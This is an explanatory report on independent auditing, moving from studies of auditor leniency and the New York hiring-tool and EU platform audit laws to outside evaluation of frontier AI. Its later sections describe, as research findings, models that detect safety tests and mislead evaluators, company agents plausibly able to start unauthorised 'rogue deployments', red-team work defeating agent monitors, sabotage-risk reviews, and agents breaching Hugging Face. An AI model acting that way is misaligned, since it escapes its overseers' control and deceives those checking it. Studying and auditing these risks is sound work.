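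Short and colleagues could count only the violations that auditors reported, because nobody checked for ones they had missed. A team that reports more violations may be more observant or just stricter. The researchers also point out that larger factories get larger teams, which is one reason they compared each factory with itself.

### Competition between auditors

A company has less power over its auditor if it cannot threaten to switch to another. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using vehicle inspections in New York State, where private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state fixes. A garage that fails a car risks losing more than the test fee, because the car's owner may take future repairs elsewhere. Owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car.

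The researchers had records of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on how they adjusted for differences between cars and neighbourhoods. Since 93% of cars passed, even the lowest figure means that each additional garage led to passes for about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times that effect, and newly opened garages responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

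Other differences between busy and quiet areas could have produced the same pattern. But 442 garages had no customers to lose, because they tested only the vehicles of their own organisations, such as police departments and universities. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of rivals nearby.

A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but this also resets several "readiness" indicators, which are set again only after the car has been driven some distance. The rules let cars from 1996 to 2000 pass with two indicators still unset, and newer cars with only one. Bennett and colleagues found that competition raised pass rates for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones. Owners of both chose and paid their own garage, so the result is useful for designing audits. It suggests that evidence that is hard to fake can protect a test even when the customer chooses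 and pays the tester.

### Making the auditor sign

Some regulators let the company choose and pay its auditor but require the partner who led the audit to sign the report, in the hope that this will make the partner more careful. The new AI law in Illinois also has a signature rule. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied what happened when the United Kingdom introduced a partner signature rule for company accounts.

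In the first year that Britain required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report, companies reported fewer unexplained adjustments to their profits and were less likely to only just reach a profit target. Auditors also expressed reservations about more accounts, and their fees rose. Carcello and Li compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and other European countries, which makes it less likely that an international trend caused the change. Liu (2017) found in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* that financial analysts in Britain also had better information afterwards, partly because audits had improved.

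In the Netherlands, by contrast, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues found no substantial change in several measures of audit quality after a signature rule took effect. Their paper, *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner*, used the United Kingdom as a comparison because it had not adopted such a rule at the same time. A later study of American audits, *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, describes the earlier findings on naming partners as mixed. Requiring a signature costs little and may help, but on this evidence it is a poor substitute for changing who chooses the auditor or rechecking the work.

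### Comparing the designs

The studies differ in what they changed and in how well the researchers could tell a good audit from a bad one.

| Setting | What changed | Yardstick for the auditor's work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat plants | Choice, payment, back-checks and bonuses together | Repeat measurements | Cannot separate the parts |
| Italian towns | Choice | Town finances | Measures results of audits, not their accuracy |
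| Bond ratings | Payment | A rival's ratings and later defaults | Only two agencies, in the 1970s |
| Supplier factories | Payment, team and repeat visits | Other audits of the same factory | Nobody rechecked the audits |
| New York garages | Number of rivals | Results for similar cars | Customers always chose and paid |
| British and Dutch accounts | Personal signature | Accounting statistics | Conflicting results |

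Except for the findings on defaults, studies of choice, payment and competition mostly find that auditors are more lenient when the audited party has more power over them. The evidence is stronger because the results are similar in such different industries, but the size of the effect varies a great deal. In Gujarat, over both years, auditors under the old system reported 17% of readings as above the limit, against 32% under the new one, which is 47% fewer violations. When factories paid for their own labour audits, auditors reported 8% fewer. The gap may mean that payment is only a small part of the problem, or that Gujarat's audit market was unusually corrupt. Journals may also be more willing to publish studies that find bias than studies that find none, so the published effects could be larger than the typical one.

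### From smokestacks to AI safety

The most important difference between auditing a smokestack and auditing an AI company is that a second inspector can measure the same smoke. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre and the back-check shows 300, the auditor has to explain the difference. Two auditors who disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate could both be honest, and either could be right. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for guessing the second auditor's opinion.

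The Gujarat design should carry over fairly well to the questions in an AI audit that have a checkable answer. At Tarnfield, a second team could check the first team's count of 63 accounts that can read the model's weights. It could also check whether the company ran the safety tests it promised, on the version of the model that it released, before the release date. The design is poorly suited to judging whether a limit of 40 accounts is strict enough, or whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is acceptable.

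Judgements about AI risk can't be checked against a measurable truth, so they probably leave auditors more room to be lenient than the tests in Gujarat and New York did, and make leniency harder to prove. Gujarat's auditors faked numbers that anyone with the right equipment could have checked, because hardly anyone did until the experiment. In New York, competition corrupted the test that was easier to manipulate. The closest evidence on judgement is the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, in which auditors were somewhat more lenient towards a company that they imagined had hired them.

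Even a physical measurement can mislead if the product being tested can detect the test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how the carmaker installed devices that could detect laboratory testing and change how the car behaved. A back-check in the same laboratory would have confirmed the first result. An AI model that detects a safety test could mislead a second evaluator in the same way, so a back-check on a model needs a different kind of test, or records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

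Another difficulty is that an AI company may change its model or its permissions in the days between the audit and the back-check. The typical back-check in Gujarat came ten days after the audit, when a textile plant was still burning much the same fuel. To deal with such changes, the auditor could keep a dated copy of the evidence, including the logs and the exact model version, though a company would worry about where those copies ended up.

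There are too few frontier developers for a regulator to judge auditors by repeating a sample of whole audits. If six companies each had one audit a year and the regulator repeated 20% of them, it would repeat about one a year, which is far too few to tell a careless auditor from an unlucky one. Sampling individual findings would work better. In an audit that recorded 300 facts, a second team could recheck 60 of them and learn a good deal about the first team's honesty.

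Gujarat's 29% rate of false findings should not be expected in AI audits. The plants there were small or medium-sized, and many paid less for an audit than it cost to carry out. Frontier developers can afford proper audits, and some want a credible report to show customers and governments. But a well-paid auditor still has a reason to please the client, as rating agencies did with bond issuers, who also had plenty of money.

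Random assignment would be harder to copy. The Gujarat researchers could draw on dozens of certified audit firms doing a routine job with standard equipment. Far fewer organisations could examine a frontier model, and the Italian results suggest that expertise is worth keeping. Duflo and colleagues expected that assigning auditors for several years might be better where they need time to learn a client's business. An AI auditor assigned for three years would have time to learn where the copies of the weights are, and the company could not cut the term short if it disliked the first report. But in the factory study, returning auditors reported fewer violations, so a long term would make back-checks by a different team more important.

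## Audits the law already requires of hiring tools and online platforms

Two laws already make companies hire outside auditors to check automated systems. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Both took effect before anyone had agreed on standards for auditing algorithms, and frontier AI lacks agreed audit standards today, though neither law was written with AI catastrophes in mind.

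### The calculation New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023 and takes complaints through a web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

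The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio is the share of one group that the tool selects, divided by the share of the most-selected group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 200 |
| Selected for interview | 60 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

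US agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The employer in this example, at 0.67, falls below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the result and keep using the tool, though someone might sue under other laws.

The city's rules give the example of a made-up tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Women's ratio is 0.82, which looks acceptable. When the auditor also splits the groups by race, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% in the highest-scoring groups, for a ratio of 0.33. But the example includes only 12 Asian women, and one more high score among them would have raised the ratio to 0.44. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids misleading ratios from small samples but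 also hides how the tool treats the smallest groups.

An impact ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job, and the required audit doesn't cover age or disability.

### Who may carry out the audit

The city's rules bar auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who work for or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. A similar rule would have prevented the worst of Andersen's conflict at Enron. But the employer can still choose its auditor, pay the fee and switch to another the next year. The rules don't require auditors to hold any qualification, and no public body keeps a list of approved auditors.

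For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts during the law's first six months. They found little agreement about what an auditor was. Some interviewees carried out audits and wrote the reports. Others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on reducing bias, or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. Several also sold training, software or legal advice, and two said such work paid better than helping clients with the audit itself. Some employers had done the audit in-house, reasoning that another department was independent, although the rules exclude the employer's own employees.

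Two interviewees thought being paid by the client could compromise them. Others wanted looser rules on independence. One said that working closely with clients on their record-keeping had made a better audit possible. This is a reasonable point about access, but Enron's directors also thought that its auditor, Andersen, could do a better audit by working closely with the company.

Getting the data was often the hardest part of an audit. The law binds employers, but the vendor that built the tool usually holds the data, and vendors cited trade secrets and confidentiality agreements as reasons not to share it. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race. One client assumed its applicants were half men and half women because the US population is. Some auditors guessed people's race or sex from their names, which the city's guidance forbids.

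Auditors also had a good deal of freedom to choose what to test. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let an audit leave out some past data, such as particular time periods, if the report discloses the omission. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that, if acting in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

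### Why a missing audit proves little

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

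Outsiders cannot tell whether the 95% of these employers that published no audit broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may consider its tool exempt, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have decided not to publish a bad report. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but not that it failed to.

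The problem is the definition of a covered tool, which must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's rules say a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the software's score 51% of the weight and an interview 49%, so it needs an audit. The other weights them equally and never lets the score overrule the interview, so it doesn't. Job applicants can't see the weights and have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision that the law doesn't apply.

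Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and many may have been right. According to Groves and colleagues, interviewees who knew how the law was drafted blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for its narrow definition. Civil-society groups had warned in public comments that the phrase "substantially assist" would let employers exempt themselves.

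Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Plaintiffs could use a published ratio of 0.67 as evidence. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. The law requires publication, but an employer that claims to be exempt can choose which results to publish.

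### What the published audits contain

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would break that rule.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer than it looks to the earlier finding of 9 low ratios out of 386, or 2.3%, because a single audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, and the ratios were unrelated, an audit with 30 of them would have at least one low ratio about half the time. A reader who wants to know whether a tool is fair therefore needs to decide whether to look at the typical ratio or the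 worst one, and the law gives no guidance on this.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and the sex or race of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*a* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). The extremes assume that every unknown applicant belonged to that group, and that the tool rejected or selected all of them.

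In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 16% (40/250) if none were selected, or as high as 36% (90/250) if all were. With the men's rate held at 30%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.20. Across the audits that disclosed how many people were of unknown sex or race, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

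Some audits barely tested the tool. The rules allow made-up "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of reports used it. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and random scores will show no bias on average, whatever the tool does to real people. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Real data could be uninformative too. Employers may pool their data with that of other employers using the same tool, and some reports from different companies contained identical results. As a result, an employer that rejects everyone below a high score could publish much the same figures as one with a lower cut-off, even if the two employers' hiring affected women very differently.

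Some auditors and vendors still made sweeping claims. One auditor gave tools a "passed" grade even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool on anything. The firm may have been lenient, or clients whose tools failed may not have published the reports.

### How the city enforced the law

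In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The gap is large even if some of the 17 turn out not to be violations. DCWP had an enforcement workbook and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it did not use the workbook or consult the office when judging possible violations.

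DCWP relied mainly on complaints but received few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Even with a working hotline, the agency would have caught few violations, because applicants seldom know that a tool has rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave it.

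The agency replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second point is weak because the law makes non-compliance nearly impossible to detect from outside. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to look for violators beyond those named in complaints, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

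Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Its audits were probably among those under review, and the firm would gain from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on complying. Its account of the Comptroller's main findings agrees with Timko and Schmidt's.

Enforcement may become tougher. DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

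### The EU's yearly audits of large platforms

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission formally decides which services meet the threshold, so a missing report is easy to notice. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

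The EU's rules on consulting by auditors are stricter than New York's. A firm cannot audit a platform if it sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, and it must promise not to sell any for a year afterwards. Its fee cannot depend on the result. The platform must change auditors after ten consecutive years, but before then it has nine chances to renew the contract or hire another firm.

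Each audit must end in an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the text of Article 37 reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor has to recommend specific changes and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. An auditor that cannot reach an opinion on some point must explain why. Platforms publish the reports but may remove confidential information.

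The Commission adopted more detailed rules for these audits in October 2023. Auditors must reach their conclusions with "a reasonable level of assurance" (quoted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024), which in financial auditing means high confidence but not certainty. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a draft of the rules also borrowed accounting's way of dividing the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts: the risk that a breach occurs, the risk that the company's own controls miss it, and the risk that the auditor misses it too.

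Accountants often multiply the three risks. Suppose a platform has a 20% chance of breaking a certain rule, its controls would miss 30% of breaches, and the auditor's tests would miss 25% of the rest. The chance of an undetected breach is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 1.5%. If the auditor believed instead that the controls missed only 5%, it would put the risk at 1% before running any tests. An auditor who trusts the company's controls too readily can therefore do very little work and still report high assurance. PwC's assessments of Facebook also relied on the company's controls.

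Large accounting firms took on much of the auditing under the DSA. In the first round, in 2024, EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also cites EY reports on Google Search and Pinterest. The consulting firms that audited under the DSA were not doing Local Law 144 audits when Groves and colleagues did their interviews, so the two laws have created rather different industries. EY has far more clients to lose than a small specialist does, but it still approved Wirecard's accounts.

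One of the rules that *Beyond the Checkbox* examines requires platforms to give users the option of recommendations that are not based on profiling. An auditor could check that the option exists and read the company's description of how it works. A stronger test would be to create two accounts, watch only football on one and only cooking on the other, then turn profiling off on both. If the first account still gets football and the second still gets cooking, the option probably doesn't work. *Beyond the Checkbox* argues for adding tests of the algorithms themselves to these audits.

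An audit's result also depends on how many posts the auditor samples. Suppose 1% of the posts a platform has left online are illegal. A random sample of 100 posts would contain no illegal ones 37% of the time, but a sample of 500 would miss them less than 1% of the time. Someone with legal training would have to judge each post, so the larger sample costs much more. An auditor bidding for next year's contract has a reason to choose the smaller sample unless a rule sets a minimum size.

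Many of the DSA's duties are harder to test than these. Platforms must assess whether their services create serious risks to elections, public health or children, and then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce those risks. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote the assessment, but needs a benchmark to decide whether its measures against election manipulation were effective, and the law doesn't supply one. New York's law specifies exactly what auditors must calculate, though not what result is acceptable. The DSA requires auditors to reach a verdict, but for its broadest duties it leaves them and the platforms to work out what to measure. Auditors of frontier AI safety are likely to face the same problem of reaching a verdict without being told what to measure.

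### Auditors writing their own criteria

People who audited algorithms had anticipated many of these gaps. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in or close to the field for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which recommended making audits compulsory, holding them to clearly defined standards, publishing the main findings, and possibly accrediting auditors. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues warned that some auditors in other industries had already been compromised by who chose and paid them, had struggled to get access, or had worked to vague standards.

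New York made the audits compulsory but left most of the details open, so auditors improvised. One firm that Groves and colleagues interviewed combined an international standard for assurance work with draft criteria from another audit organisation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes practitioners writing their own criteria for Local Law 144. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm built to automate the required tests, and list the law's metrics and data requirements among the problems they ran into. Each of these efforts may be careful, but when every firm writes its own criteria, a client can choose the firm with the easiest ones, and two clean reports may mean quite different things.

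Auditors were inconsistent even in calculating the impact ratio, the part of the law that looks most exact. The law defines the ratio so that it can never be more than 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Auditors who apply a one-line formula differently will probably differ much more over whether an AI company's safeguards are "adequate".

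Most of the proposed fixes would cost little. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks job seekers, however much weight employers say they give the result. Both Wright and colleagues and Gerchick and colleagues want all reports kept in one public collection, in a standard format, so that employers can't quietly replace or remove them. Groves and colleagues want standards for auditors and a body to oversee auditors, perhaps modelled on the US board that inspects financial auditors.

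A law such as the Illinois audit mandate will cover so few frontier developers that anyone could notice if one of them published nothing. A company's discretion would matter more in deciding what the audit covers. If Tarnfield could decide that the law did not cover its research cluster, it would publish its report on time but leave out the copies of the weights stored there.

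## How outside evaluators examine frontier models today

A small group of organisations already tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims, mostly because the developers have agreed to it. Much of this work is evaluation rather than auditing. Brundage and colleagues assessed the field as of December 2025 and found large gaps in all seven dimensions they examined: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale and independence (counted as one). During 2026 some evaluators got much deeper access and began to examine companies as well as models, but the companies still decide whom to let in and have a large say in what becomes public.

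### Who does the work and who pays for it

Governments run some of the largest teams. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more than 100 technical staff and £66m a year in funding, according to figures Brundage and colleagues collected in January 2026. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had substantially less. Among the nonprofits, METR had 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20. SecureBio assesses biological risks. Brundage and colleagues guessed that the whole specialist workforce was a few hundred people.

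Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most of these groups. METR takes donations from foundations, individuals and AISI, and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies and employees of frontier developers, but it accepts a large amount of free model use from the companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses in its public reports whether they did.

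The number of audits METR could do is probably limited more by the difficulty of finding staff than by money. In August 2026 METR announced about $71m in new commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so $71m would pay for more than a hundred. METR's website listed 27 technical staff in November 2026.

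### How access changed in 2026

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send a model prompts and read its replies, as any customer can. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of how the model reached an answer, such as its chain of thought (the working notes it writes before replying). "White-box" access includes the model's weights. Evaluators who got a model before its launch rarely had it for more than a few weeks, and some had to finish in days.

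Brundage and colleagues describe companies that updated a model halfway through an outside evaluation, which made the earlier results useless, or switched to a weaker version without telling the evaluator when their servers were busy. An evaluator could then report that a model was safe after partly testing a different one.

Access improved in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, read the raw chains of thought and see non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to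 start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the companies' defences. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The pilot addressed two of the complaints that Brundage and colleagues had made a few months earlier. Most assessments had covered models about to go on sale, but this one covered the companies' internal work, whether or not they planned to release anything. It also included two companies that had been less open. Google DeepMind had often mentioned outside testers without naming them, and Meta's use of them had varied.

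METR has tested safeguards too. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published the results of three weeks of similar work at OpenAI. Both exercises tested the safeguards directly instead of relying on the company's description of them, and both found new vulnerabilities.

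In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", the deepest access any outside evaluator has had so far. The team has six members, with company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A team that stays at a company could notice if the company changes a model after the model has been assessed, which evaluators with three weeks of access cannot do. But the arrangement would be hard to copy widely, because placing six people at each of the six companies that have agreed to hire auditors would take 36 people, more than METR's entire technical staff.

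Deeper access also means that evaluators hold more confidential information that could leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a code name. This protects the company but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the work. Attackers stole a METR key in 2026, but it gave access only to public models, and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

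Outside evaluators still leave large areas almost unexamined. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture and no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The closest thing to an audit so far is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic makes a claim about risk and sets out its evidence, and METR judges whether the evidence supports the claim. In the first report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that the models might act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the full draft and the redacted one, so METR could see what would be withheld from the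 public. METR also examined evaluation results and descriptions of the safeguards, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count this among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance, at which an auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. They note that even the deeper pilots up to then had involved only limited internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the companies on certain points. An auditor with such limited access can find flaws in the company's argument but is unlikely to find evidence that the company left out.

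Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) published a review of each version.

METR was much more critical of another Anthropic report that May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support its conclusion:

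- The survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one answer shifts the result by five percentage points.
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of information that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR publicly rejected the company's reasoning, a disagreement that a simple pass or fail would have hidden.

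Here too METR published reviews of both the original and a version with planned corrections, and told readers to rely on its review of the original. This is an easy way to deal with a problem Tarnfield's auditor faced, that correcting errors can turn into negotiating the verdict. It lets the company fix its mistakes while keeping them visible to readers.

### An assessment with employee-like access

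METR had much deeper access in autumn 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and reviewed part of the company's August risk report. This access did not settle the question, as METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure what to make of it. An accountant can usually determine how much money a company has from its full bank statements, but no comparable method exists for measuring how much AI speeds up a laboratory's research, even with access to all its records.

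To make up for some of Anthropic's redactions, METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence they are missing. But METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Two weeks earlier, METR had published a much more limited review of a different section of the same risk report. Both could accurately be described as METR reviews of Anthropic's risk report, despite their difference in depth. For the earlier one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal document and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had started before the new terms took effect. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers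 changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

### What evaluators agree to before they start

The terms of these agreements used to be mostly secret. METR now publishes the main ones with its results, and they varied a good deal within a single year:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What a company could do to the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Internal models, chains of thought and other non-public information | Withdraw silently, or redact or anonymise its own non-public information |
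| Review of Anthropic on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

OpenAI kept a similar right to redact the investigation into its agents' breach of Hugging Face, as Goyal and colleagues reported.

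The right to withdraw silently is the most troubling of these terms. If five companies had joined the pilot and the one with the worst results had withdrawn after seeing its private report, the public report would have described only the other four, and readers would not have known about the fifth. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the terms allowed it. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

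METR told readers only about the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies had other details removed without any note in the report. However, no company could veto the industry-wide report. Each got a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and Brundage's group AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate on standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers evaluators' access, conflicts of interest, freedom to reach their own conclusions, published methods and handling of sensitive information. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies the standard to its assessments.

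SecureBio asks for access to versions of a model without safety filters or safety training. These versions show what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. If SecureBio thinks its access was inadequate, it has to say so in its public report.

SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results, and it does not allow any AI developer to control its work through money or management. But a company can still pay it for an assessment, which gives it an incentive to please a client who might hire it again.

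SecureBio controls its analysis and what it publishes in its report. The developer sees a draft and can point out confidential business information, but cannot redact results to hide poor performance. SecureBio discloses whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. But information can be both confidential and embarrassing, and SecureBio would have to settle any dispute over redacting it with the company it was assessing. An independent arbitrator would help. Brundage and colleagues propose mediation for related disputes over what auditors may see.

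SecureBio goes further than AEF-1 in guarding against companies that train their models on the test. It keeps some tasks private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. If a model solves 80% of the tasks outsiders have seen but only 55% of equally hard private ones, it has probably encountered some of the non-private tasks in training. SecureBio also gives companies only summary scores, so they cannot work on individual questions.

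Governments have also begun to write guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the EU, has shifted its focus to the science of evaluation. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) sets out good practice for evaluators. Neither this guidance nor AEF-1 gives anyone the power to disqualify a poor evaluator.

### Four levels of assurance

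AEF-1 is mostly about how evaluators should behave. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are about how much a reader can rely on the result. At each level, the auditor takes less on trust:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and some internal information | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
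| 2: moderate | Months or more; samples of training logs, computing records, and interviews across the company | That the parts it sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving it | $1m or more |
| 3: high | Several years; weights, training data and all relevant staff and records | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
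| 4: very high | Continuous; surprise inspections and tests of the hardware itself | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call these costs very uncertain. They want level 1 to be the minimum for all frontier AI, and they want the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR had some of the access expected at level 2, but it examined one subject rather than the whole company.

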